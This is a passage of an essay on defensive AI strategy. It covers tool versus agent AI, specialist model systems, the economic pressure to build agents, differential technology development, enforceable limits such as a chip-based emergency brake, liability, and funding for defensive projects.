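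The obvious difficulty is that a user could repeatedly ask which action would best achieve some goal and connect the answers to a program that carries them out. A system trained only to predict text can also learn to imitate agents, as the writer Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bengio and his colleagues hope to avoid this by training Scientist AI to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

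In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a "society" of small specialist models. A lightweight general model would split up each question and send the parts to specialists. To assess a new drug, it might use one model trained in biochemistry and another trained in law. Each specialist would learn from an organised map of its field, such as a database of medical facts and the links between them.

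The main arguments for this design are lower energy use and better reasoning, not safety. Only the relevant specialists would run for each question, and some could run on a phone. The design resembles Drexler's services, and people could inspect the messages between the models. But Belova and colleagues expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as it gains specialists, so the whole system might be general and highly capable. A superhuman virology specialist would also be dangerous by itself.

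### The pressure to build agents

Branwen argues that tools will lose out to agents because agents perform better. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Acting also helps a system learn. Suppose a researcher wants the lowest effective dose of a drug out of 1,000 possible doses, and every dose above some threshold works. The researcher needs at most ten tests if each result determines the next test, but 999 if they have to choose all the tests in advance.

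Human supervisors can also make a system worse. Teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. Branwen writes that by about 2007, these teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

His argument about performance is convincing for many tasks, but an agent that designs slightly better vaccines may not be worth the additional danger. Some advantages of agency also need very little autonomy. For example, a short program can choose the next dose to test without being able to do anything else. And in slow defences, such as deflecting an asteroid, letting people approve each decision reduces performance very little.

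The economic pressure to build agents is harder to counter. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, compares a simulated economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them. Between 2025 and 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and by 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large as the other. The median advantage is 2.6 points a year, which over 20 years would make the economy only about 1.7 times as large, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth must account for much of the 3.6-fold difference.

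Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and that switching to them is not costly. In the model, human population growth also limits the growth of the tool economy, which largely explains why agents do better than tools. On these assumptions, giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP.

Safety could plausibly be worth that much. If a country values its whole future at 50 times its present annual GDP, avoiding an additional 2.4% to 5.6% chance of losing that future would justify the sacrifice. But a company that builds agents collects much of the profit and bears only a tiny share of the risk. Companies are therefore unlikely to build only tools unless laws or customers push them to.

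### Which technologies are defensive?

Work on defence can also speed up dangerous AI. A test that helps developers train a good negotiator might help them train a manipulator, and a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. A project that brings forward a defence by six months and dangerous AI by a week is probably still worthwhile, but speeding up both equally does not change which arrives first. Helping hospitals or health departments adopt existing tools should do less to speed up dangerous AI than inventing better training methods.

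Inventors often misjudge how people will use their work. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. Sandberg recounts that in the 1960s, officials told the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his research on how surfaces reflect radar had no significant military value. They let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop stealth bombers.

Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. They are hardest to predict for general-purpose technologies, because the uses are so varied. Differential development is therefore a clear guide for air filters and DNA screening but a much weaker one for large language models.

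Post-quantum cryptography is one of the clearest successes of building defensive tools first. Engineers began developing it long before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to break existing encryption. Replacement standards were therefore ready when AI models found weaknesses in some current cryptography in 2026, so preparing for quantum computers helped with this danger too.

### Enforcing limits

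According to Sandberg, bans work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. Training the most powerful AI models requires large data centres, but copying a finished model requires far less equipment. Many companies and governments want these models, and no single authority controls them all.

Bans are also more likely to fail as the number of developers grows. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to build something dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.95²⁰). Useful defensive projects, for the same reason, are more likely to be funded when there are more potential funders. If 20 funders each have an independent 20% chance of supporting a project, there is a 99% chance that at least one will.

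Fixed limits can also go out of date. Buterin points to California's proposed AI law SB 1047, which would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments would have to keep revising Aguirre's computing limits for the same reason.

Buterin's emergency brake would be built into industrial AI chips. Every week, a chip would need electronic signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own military. But any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and countries able to make their own chips might leave out the brake.

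Such a shutdown would also disable defences that depend on large general-purpose models. Narrow programs that run on ordinary computers, such as those that link asteroid sightings, would keep working. This is a good reason to maintain narrow defences even when a general model performs slightly better. Buterin regards the shutdown option as temporary, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

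Liability would be easier to introduce, and Buterin would extend it to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security. Liability is weaker against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion.

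### Funding and results by late 2026

Much of the money for defensive tools has come from philanthropy. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, and it started in June 2025 with about $30 million. That funding, SecureBio's grant for faster pathogen detection and Britain's spending on its larger sewage programme together amount to only about a tenth of the value of the mRNA vaccine projects that the US government began closing down in 2025.

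Private investors may fund defensive tools that have paying customers. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Buterin, it advertised "def/acc", a programme for founding such companies. But Buterin notes that the leading projects in most of the fields he wants to promote are proprietary, which can make the public trust them less. Open-source projects often need donations because they can't charge everyone who benefits.

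Donors also find it hard to compare projects. In a study that Buterin cites, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number saved was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Buterin's proposed solution, "deep funding", asks human judges easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the answers to thousands of similar questions, and the system gives the most weight to the models that agree best with the judges. This is another way to use AI for judgement while people keep control of the goal.

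Software security has produced the most measurable results so far, both in flaws found and in programs proved free of certain errors. However, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November.
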